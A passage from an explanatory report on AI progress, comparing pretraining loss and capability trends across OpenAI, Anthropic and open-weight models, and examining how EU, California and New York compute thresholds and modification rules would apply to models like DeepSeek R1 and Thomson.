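These scores also have limits. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores should not be compared directly with Epoch AI's. Anthropic also tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones. This difference in settings matters less for the table, because all four of its models come from OpenAI.

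Some of the gains made at constant loss may have come from sources other than post-training and inference compute. Nait Saada and colleagues found that better pretraining text can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on a given test text. OpenAI's test consists of code, so the loss on it could fail to reflect improvements in a base model's knowledge of chemistry, for example. More efficient attention may also have contributed by freeing compute for more reinforcement learning.

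### Open-weight models with equal loss

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, allow a more systematic comparison because researchers can measure their loss directly. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov measured the loss of the base model and looked up the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The next step was to fit the formula

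ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c is how much higher a model scores than one released a year earlier whose base model had the same loss. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so capability at a fixed loss rose about 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

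The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov adjusted the losses so they do not depend on the tokeniser, and used text from after the models' training cutoff. The result was much the same for web pages, code and a mixture of other text. More drastic changes, such as using models from only one company, moved the estimate further, but 52% stayed within the error range each time.

The 52% only approximates the share of progress that came from post-training. It includes gains from longer reasoning and from any improvement in pretraining data that raised benchmark scores without lowering the loss. It leaves out the initial jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, because every model in the sample is already a reasoning model. The figure would be 42% if the same 6.9 points were compared with the 16.6 points a year that Ivanov cites as Epoch AI's frontier trend.

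Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Open-weight developers can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, which may raise their scores at a given loss, an advantage the leading companies cannot copy. The share of gains that comes from lower pretraining loss also changes over time. Nearly all of OpenAI's gain between GPT-4o and o3 came without a change in pretraining loss, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra combined a much lower loss with further post-training. A developer that could not lower its pretraining loss would probably put more effort into post-training, and Ivanov cannot predict from these data how well that would work.

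### The faster fall in 2026

OpenAI's loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to the published figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased November model out of the calculation. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

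OpenAI's pretraining loss fell unevenly in the earlier period. It fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, nearly all of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's pretraining seems to have improved quickly, stalled for almost three years and then improved quickly again.

gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter, offers an explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as the product of two years of research. Once the obstacles were gone, OpenAI could apply all of that research at once and use computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. By gw's estimate, five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, while outsiders usually put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months. There would have been time for at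 least one more scale-up. gw does not claim that this account is certainly right, but thinks that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

The account fits the long pause, but it combines more compute with better methods and does not separate their contributions. The loss figures cannot separate them either. If loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is effective compute, the fall from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra would correspond to about a 30-fold increase in effective compute. This ignores any part of the loss that no model could remove. With an exponent of −0.1, the increase would be less than sixfold. A 30-fold increase could come from 30 times the training compute, or from five times the compute and methods six times as efficient. Those methods could be a new architecture, a new optimiser or better data.

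Anthropic's pretraining loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225, which implies a fall of about 0.043 a year since April, roughly twice the earlier rate. Techkoll reports that METR also found that Anthropic's loss seemed to fall faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If so, some of OpenAI's acceleration was a recovery from that flat period.

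Very large training runs do not seem to explain Anthropic's improvement. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he says has been so fast that it now accounts for most of the growth in capability. Anthropic has not published a breakdown of that progress into data, training methods and architecture. These statements also don't include compute figures for the earlier Claude models, so growth in training compute may also have contributed.

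To separate the causes, a company would need to publish the training compute behind each loss figure. It would also need to train a model using an older recipe and the newer amount of compute, or at least extrapolate from smaller runs, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the LSTM. Changing the data and the architecture one at a time could then show how much each contributed to the remaining improvement.

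### Tokenisers and the test text

Part of the pattern could be a measurement artefact. OpenAI switched to a new tokeniser with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change.

Suppose a model's total loss on a file of 1,000 tokens is 900, or 0.90 per token. If a new tokeniser splits the same file into 950 tokens and the total loss stays the same, the loss per token rises to 0.947. That increase is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens, so the change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have hidden a real improvement.

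The drop in loss in 2026 is much harder to explain by a change of tokeniser. To lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.761 without any improvement in prediction, a new tokeniser would have to split the same code into about 19% more tokens, and developers have generally moved towards tokenisers that produce fewer. The table of four OpenAI models is also fairly safe from this problem, provided that all four use the same tokeniser.

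The choice of text is another problem. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, and points out that recent models train more heavily on code. A model can improve at predicting code without improving at predicting other text. Ivanov found that the choice of text made little difference for open-weight models, which weakens this objection. But Ivanov did not use code from OpenAI's private codebase, and a newer model may know more about the libraries and habits of OpenAI's programmers.

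OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Because every model is tested on the same text, an unusually hard file raises all of the scores, and its effect partly cancels out in comparisons. Random error could still explain the 0.002 gap between GPT-4o and o3, but it is unlikely to explain one of 0.14. The greater risk is that a small sample of one company's code poorly represents other uses of language models.

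Anthropic's loss figures come from different text than OpenAI's, so only the trends within each company are informative. Claude's lower loss (0.237, compared with 0.761 for GPT) is not evidence that Claude is the better predictor.

### Why capability did not speed up with loss

According to Techkoll, METR found no break in early 2026, in either the ECI or its own capability index, that corresponded to the sevenfold acceleration in loss reduction. Such a break might be expected if lower loss makes models more capable.

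Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026, in a research note that had less review than METR's full reports. They suggested that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts each token given the correct preceding text, but in a benchmark a reasoning model has to build on its own earlier output. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models could have improved mainly at using additional tokens, and in 2026 more of the improvement could have come from the base model. Overall capability could then rise steadily even though the sources of improvement changed.

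The four models in the table fit this explanation. o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but had learned to use a long chain of reasoning, and overfeed.news reports OpenAI's statement that such reasoning does not reduce perplexity. However, the explanation requires a coincidence in which one source of progress slows down at about the time the other speeds up. A simpler possibility is that a fall of 0.1 in loss is worth more index points in one range than in another, because the distance between two scores on a capability index depends on the statistical model and benchmarks behind it.

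### Readings of the faster growth since 2024

The capability indices showed an earlier break, in 2024. Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on past scores by fitting each to the early data and checking how well it predicted the next six months. On the three measures that accelerated, two straight lines described the scores best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

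That result links the acceleration to reasoning models, but Epoch AI could not identify which change caused it, because developers expanded reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning and increased inference compute within the same few months. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well. OpenAI's loss figures make a large improvement in its pretraining an unlikely cause of the 2024 break.

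In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company in late 2026 and found that the 2024 acceleration appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled only in late 2025. Because its earlier rate had been slightly higher than OpenAI's, it then caught up and took the lead. On this reading, each company's rate doubled once, rather than the whole field's rate doubling twice to four times its original level. Both accelerations may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic would have adopted later.

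Other observers attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal information to examine that possibility. Outsiders can check little of the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

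dprkay (2026), another commenter, in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's index scores in several ways. The preferred version has a jump with the arrival of Mythos, a family of models larger than Opus, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump of that kind would point to pretraining, since a larger model normally has a lower loss. dprkay attributes the steeper slope to Anthropic's use of Mythos in its own work, but a change of slope looks the same whatever caused it.

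Kaplan's loss figures are evidence against explaining the gains by reinforcement learning alone. From June 2024 to February 2025, Anthropic's index score rose by about 16 points a year with no change in loss. From February 2025 to June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9, it rose by about 22 points a year while the loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250. Anthropic's score therefore grew faster when its base models were improving, unlike OpenAI's in 2024. But the second interval is too long to show whether the loss began to fall before or after the acceleration of late 2025, and Anthropic may have expanded reinforcement learning at the same time.

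Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. It credited the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. Google has not published a series of its pretraining losses, so outsiders cannot tell whether that compute went mainly into pretraining or into later stages.

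Pachocki considers pretraining central to the whole period, with later techniques mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. In support, OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. DeepSeek's results also fit this view, since the reinforcement learning that transformed its largest base model did little for its smaller ones.

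Developers may not be able to use all of a base model's potential at a given time. OpenAI had base models with roughly GPT-4's loss for well over a year before o1, but they became strong at competition mathematics only after a change in post-training. The mathematical results of 2026 came from a model that had both a better base and extensive reinforcement learning, so they cannot show which contributed more.

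## Laws that use training compute as the trigger

The European Union, California and New York use training compute to decide which AI models need extra safety measures. All three count post-training as well as pretraining, so reinforcement learning adds to the total even when the pretraining loss stays the same. But this addition can be small. DeepSeek's reasoning models would have stayed well below all three thresholds, although reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

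### The three thresholds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If a model's training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it matches the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies these rules, use 10^23 FLOP as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. A network trained only to play chess falls outside these rules however much compute it used, so AlphaZero's gains from self-play would not have triggered a review.

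A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

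The EU amended the Act in 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from those for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the amendment to missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the 10^25 threshold as in force.

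California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its developer must publish a basic report with each new or substantially modified frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties:

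- They must publish, and follow, a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.
- They must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

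The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same definition and duties. Large developers that break it face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the original law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

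| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counts fine-tuning and RL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |

In both states the deadline shrinks to 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

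The United States has no federal equivalent. An earlier executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but Ansari lists it as revoked. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 instead directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Congress or a court would have to override any such law.

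### What counts as training compute

The California and New York laws count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". Neither law specifies how to calculate it.

Under the Commission's much more detailed guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the compute for generating private training data, even if they later discard some of the data. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains it on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. For reinforcement learning, the total should therefore include the compute for both right and wrong answers.

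The guidelines also list compute that developers may leave out:

- training a model whose outputs they use for distillation
- training auxiliary networks, such as reward models and the value networks in some kinds of reinforcement learning
- generating synthetic data that is publicly available
- testing the finished model
- experiments that help only through what researchers learn from them.

Some of the efficiency gains in earlier cases depended on these kinds of compute. The count for DistilBERT would leave out the compute used to train BERT. The experiments that lead to a better optimiser also do not count, and the optimiser then lowers the count for every model trained with it.

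According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's original law would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The definition in the amended law has no such clause.

Developers in the EU can estimate compute from the network's design or from the hardware. The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that speed actually used. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. A developer that makes an honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used almost 1.2 × 10^25 without notifying the Commission.

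### DeepSeek-V3 and R1 against the thresholds

Pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens). This is about a third of the EU threshold and 3% of the American ones.

The calculation uses only the active parameters because V3 is a mixture of experts. For dense models, the Commission gives the same formula but uses the total number of parameters. Using V3's total of 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU threshold, but training does not perform most of those operations.

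A new architecture can therefore keep a model below the threshold without making it less capable. Tian and colleagues found that their mixture-of-experts model was about 7 times as compute-efficient as a dense model at around 10^22 FLOP. If V3 had the same advantage, a dense model of equal quality would have needed about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and would have triggered the EU's duties.

The post-training that produced R1-Zero and R1 took at most 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.6 × 10^23 if the chips averaged 30% of their peak speed. The total for V3 and its post-training is therefore between about 3.4 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, at most 38% of the EU threshold. DeepSeek would have needed at least 12 times as much post-training compute to reach the EU threshold, and more than 180 times as much to reach the American ones.

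The official count for R1 might be even lower. Much of R1's fine-tuning data came from R1-Zero, which accounted for more than two thirds of the GPU-hours. DeepSeek could argue that R1-Zero was a parent model used for distillation and leave its training out of the count.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of these duties applied. If the company released a similar model in the EU today, the Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. The definitions of a frontier model in California and New York include no such alternative.

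DeepSeek's later models show how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. Pretraining the larger V4 model took about 10^25 FLOP, so whether it passed the EU threshold depends on the exact estimate. V4.1-Flash performed about as well before post-training but took only 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Even leading models may fall below the American thresholds. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. If that figure includes post-training, California's law did not require reports on those releases, though Anthropic could still publish them.

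### The case against compute thresholds

Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between training compute and risk is unstable, so a model with more compute is not always more dangerous. As Ansari summarises the argument, thresholds also ignore the gains developers can make after training. Evidence from language models supports Hooker's claim that the link is unstable, because models have improved in ways that don't add to a compute count. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on a broad test of knowledge. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better training text alone matched the effect of a 12-fold increase in compute.

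Ansari also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a small model into a larger one, or use more inference compute. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used for fine-tuning and, when a developer builds a model from existing weights, the compute that went into those weights. They do not count the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions.

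Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimated how much difference inference could make. Earlier studies had found that ten times as much inference compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute. Ord turned this into a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute (four orders of magnitude more) would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Its training compute would be below all three thresholds, but it would perform like a model above them.

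The rule applies only if the model can make good use of the extra compute. Ord notes that many methods reach a point where more inference brings no improvement. GPT-4o, for example, gained little on AIME 2024 from a vote among 64 answers. Reasoning models benefit much more because reinforcement learning has trained them to use long answers, and all three laws count that training. The gap in the laws is therefore largest for models like R1, which need little extra training to use a lot of inference well.

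Ord considered adding inference compute to the threshold but noted that current laws classify models, whereas a limit that included inference would depend on how each user runs a model. Someone could use 100,000 times the normal amount of inference compute on a few important tasks and very little on everything else. Ord suggested a second, lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. R1 would have met it, but regulators would have to decide which kinds of post-training qualify.

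Ord also considered that developers might use the extra inference during training, for example to write better training data. The EU threshold would count some of this, since the guidelines include the compute used to generate private data. The California and New York laws do not mention synthetic data. Ord was writing when scaling up pretraining seemed to have stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again in 2026. Training compute therefore still matters, though inference can add to what it achieves.

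Ansari proposes supplementing thresholds with controls on the use of models, and reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring use, verifying what a provider runs and enforcing limits. For example, cloud companies could verify their customers' identities, or providers could monitor a model's written reasoning. Commercial providers already use the technology that 15 of the 20 would need. But none of the mechanisms would be adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself, and monitoring individual requests raises privacy concerns. Mechanisms that depend on a cloud provider are also much less effective when people run a downloaded model on their own hardware.

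### Compute as a first filter

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter for identifying models that need closer examination. Capability tests then determine how dangerous those models are and what precautions they need. On this view, a threshold can be an imprecise measure of risk as long as it excludes the great majority of harmless models with little effort and lets few dangerous ones through.

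One practical advantage of using compute as the trigger is that developers can estimate it before a large training run, because they must reserve the chips in advance. A capability test requires at least a partly trained model. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but chose it partly because developers can calculate it fairly easily. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider how early developers can tell whether the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. The department can only recommend that the legislature change the definitions.

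The EU law works much like the filter that Heim and Koessler describe. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP can submit benchmark results to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. Safeguards alone do not exempt the developer, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk rather than as evidence that there is no risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but it must first identify them.

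A threshold set too low makes some developers test harmless models or prove that they are exempt, while one set too high may leave a dangerous model untested. This is a reason to set a first filter low, but the pressure in the EU may be to raise it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would leave fewer models to review but would also exclude more models like R1.

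The EU defines an advanced model by comparing it with the best available at the time, so the required level of capability rises as the field progresses. But a model that could help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous after a stronger one appears. If the Commission raises the compute threshold to keep pace with the best models, it could exempt some models that are as capable as those it reviews now.

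As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, training compute becomes a better filter in one respect, because the total reflects more of the gain from post-training. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold between o1 and o3. If DeepSeek had used ten times as much post-training compute on V3, the total would have been at most 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. With a hundred times as much, it would have been at least 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed or better. That is above the EU threshold but below the American ones.

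But larger compute budgets also make it harder to know in advance which models will cross the threshold. A developer can extend reinforcement learning for as long as it keeps producing gains, so a model may reach the threshold months after pretraining. The Commission therefore expects developers of models below the threshold to keep monitoring each model's total training compute throughout its lifetime.

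Reinforcement learning also changes the compute calculation, because the model writes each answer and then trains on it. In the usual approximation, writing takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token and training takes 6, for a total of about 8. For V3, a group of 16 answers with 10,000 tokens each would take about 5 × 10^16 FLOP. It would take roughly 140 million such groups to bring V3 up to the EU threshold.

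Distillation limits the benefit of counting reinforcement learning compute. After one developer completes a long training run, another can fine-tune a model on the outputs using much less compute. DeepSeek found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model performed better when fine-tuned on R1's outputs than when trained directly with reinforcement learning. Under the EU guidelines, the compute used to train R1 would not count towards the smaller model's total.

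### How quickly a compute cap loses force

The three laws allow developers to train above the threshold if they meet certain duties. A proposed international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence would instead ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of V3's training compute. Forethought describes the proposal as assuming that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. Models trained under a fixed cap would then keep getting more capable, so the agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms. Such a restriction would normally be a bad idea, according to the proposal.

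Forethought argues that the threefold figure is probably too high for a world with a cap. Past estimates come from a period when training runs were growing rapidly, and some of the measured progress came from methods such as the transformer, whose advantage over older methods increases with compute. If training runs stop growing, the advantage of existing methods stops growing too, and further progress has to come from new discoveries.

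According to the figures Forethought uses for 2017 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss halved about every 7 months as training runs grew. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the halving time would have been about 13 months, a 1.9-fold gain a year. Patel and Han separately compared recipes and data from 2019 and 2025 at small, fixed compute budgets and found a 1.57-fold gain a year.

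Mohri and colleagues estimated that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the proposed cap. The table shows how long it would take, at these rates, for a run at the cap to match what 5 × 10^26 FLOP can achieve with today's methods.

| Source of the estimate | Gain per year | Years to match |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed international agreement | 3-fold | 5.7 |
| Forethought, compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 1.9-fold | 9.7 |
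| Patel and Han, small experiments | 1.57-fold | 13.8 |

The true rate of progress under a compute cap could be even lower. Nearly all of the gain at 10^18 FLOP came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, which developers cannot do again. Forethought expects much slower progress at fixed compute unless there is another change of that size.

Other evidence suggests that a cap could become less effective sooner than these lower rates imply. The rates cover only pretraining, so they exclude gains from reinforcement learning and distillation. Strict data filtering also seems to help small training runs more than large ones, so developers under a cap would keep its benefit. The cap would limit only training compute, and developers could keep increasing inference compute.

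Reinforcement learning may depend on scale. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models failed, and Forethought thinks the method likely works better at larger scales, though it finds no conclusive evidence. But a cap of 10^24 FLOP might not be low enough to prevent reinforcement learning from working. DeepSeek's method did work on a 32-billion-parameter model, and a developer could train a dense model of that size on about 5 trillion tokens without exceeding the cap.

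A cap would also change where researchers look for improvements. Leading companies have kept moving to larger training runs, so they may have missed useful methods at 10^24 FLOP. They might find more of these methods if everyone worked below the same limit. Forethought acknowledges that if different methods become useful at different scales, past progress is a weaker guide to future progress, which could be faster or slower.

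The agreement's case for restricting research is therefore weaker than a threefold yearly gain suggests, at least for pretraining. The case is harder to judge for post-training, because no study has measured how quickly post-training methods improve at fixed total compute.

Scale dependence also counts against the opposite policy, in which governments let training runs grow but try to slow algorithmic progress. As runs grow, methods that help most at large scales become easier to notice. Forethought's example of such a policy is AI 2040, a proposal under which the largest runs would grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a poor version might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at today's scale, so researchers would probably notice it before long.

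## Rules that use a model's lineage or a change to it as the trigger

A threshold on total training compute can miss a change that makes an existing model much more capable but uses little additional compute. Other rules require a review when a developer releases a new model or changes an existing one enough. The people who write these rules have to decide which changes count. R1 is a good test case because DeepSeek built it from V3 with the same architecture and at most 16% more training compute, yet R1 is much better at reasoning.

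### New and modified models in the EU

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run. Any later training by the same developer, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers also distil, compress and merge models, which makes it hard to separate one model from the next. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the final text applies the compute test for new models only to outside developers.

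V3 and R1 would therefore count as one model. If a model has systemic risk, its developer must still assess the risks throughout the model's life, with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before key decisions. But V3 took too little compute for the Commission to presume systemic risk, so DeepSeek's main duty after training R1 would have been to update its documentation. Developers of open-source models are exempt from much of that duty.

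A new pretraining run, by contrast, starts a new model even if the result is no better than the old one. Most new architectures therefore lead to a new model, because developers usually have to pretrain them. Solar Open 2, for example, reused few of its predecessor's weights. DeepSeek's V3.2 was an exception. DeepSeek made it in 2025 by adding a sparse form of attention to an existing V3 model and training it on about 0.95 trillion more tokens, roughly 6% of V3's original total. Under the guidelines, V3.2 would still be the same model as V3.

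The definition may also affect the grace period that gives developers until August 2027 to bring older models into line with the Act. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), another law firm's analysis, notes that the guidelines do not fully settle whether later changes to a model end this grace period. If a developer's own training never creates a new model, the developer could argue that it can keep upgrading an old one under the longer deadline.

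### The one-third test for outside developers

When someone else modifies a model, the guidelines ask whether the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If so, the modifier becomes the provider of the new version, the party responsible for meeting the Act's duties. The rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. For further training on text, the ratio is approximately

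6ND′ / 6ND = D′ / D

where N is the number of parameters used for each token, D is the number of tokens in the original training and D′ is the number in the modification. N cancels out, so the test treats large and small models alike, which is why the Commission chose a relative threshold. But the ratio depends only on the amount of added training, regardless of what the model learns from it. An outside developer would have to train V3 on about 4.9 trillion more tokens to reach a third.

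A modifier who passes the test has to document only the change and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version has it too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

Suppose an outside company had turned V3 into R1. A third of V3's pretraining compute is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The post-training took at most 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of that. The company would not have become the provider under this test, despite the large gain in reasoning.

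The official count might be even lower. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. Reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate answers, about a quarter of the total by the usual approximation. The guidelines do not specify whether this compute counts as a direct contribution.

The European Commission says that few modifications may currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, but it expects the number to grow. With ten times R1's post-training compute, the ratio would be about 48% if the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. But a threshold of a third looks too high for reasoning training, which Ho and Berg estimate produces gains that would otherwise take far more compute than it uses.

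### Thomson, a model built on Qwen

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how an outside developer made large changes to existing models. The information company Thomson Reuters built general-purpose models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, with an emphasis on legal, tax and journalistic work. For the larger one, it updated all the weights of Qwen3.5-397B, which uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000, but the whole development effort cost about $40 million.

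| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Average across benchmarks | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| Long context | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 |
| Robustness (a safety measure) | 66.7 | 60.3 |

Chen and colleagues compare the overall improvement to as much as seven months of progress at the leading companies. Some safety results improved and others got worse, so earlier tests of Qwen would have been a poor guide to Thomson's behaviour.

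The project never had more than 368 B200 chips, each with a peak speed of about 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. By the Commission's hardware formula, running them for three weeks at 30% of peak speed comes to at most 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Alibaba trained the previous generation, Qwen3, on 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same number for Qwen3.5-397B, pretraining took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the final Thomson run added about 12% to that, well below a third.

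The result could be different if Thomson Reuters could not estimate Qwen's training compute. In that case, the guidelines replace the ratio with a fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. Thomson Reuters's run would be below the higher threshold but about 13 times the lower one. Whether this training makes the company a provider could therefore depend on what it knew about the original model.

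### Updates under the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice gives more weight to what has changed in a model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must run light tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points and can base them on time, training compute, inference compute, stages of development or access to the model.

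The developer must carry out a full risk assessment before release, and again when it has reason to think the last one no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include a material change in capabilities through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

An upgrade like the one from V3 to R1 would almost certainly meet this condition if the original model had systemic risk. The code also covers gains from inference compute, which the compute thresholds leave out. Its weakness is that "material" has no numerical definition, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change qualifies.

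The code by Samwald and colleagues allows for many versions of the same model, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A developer's assessment has to cover the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few safeguards and those in wide use, so testing only a weak version does not satisfy the code.

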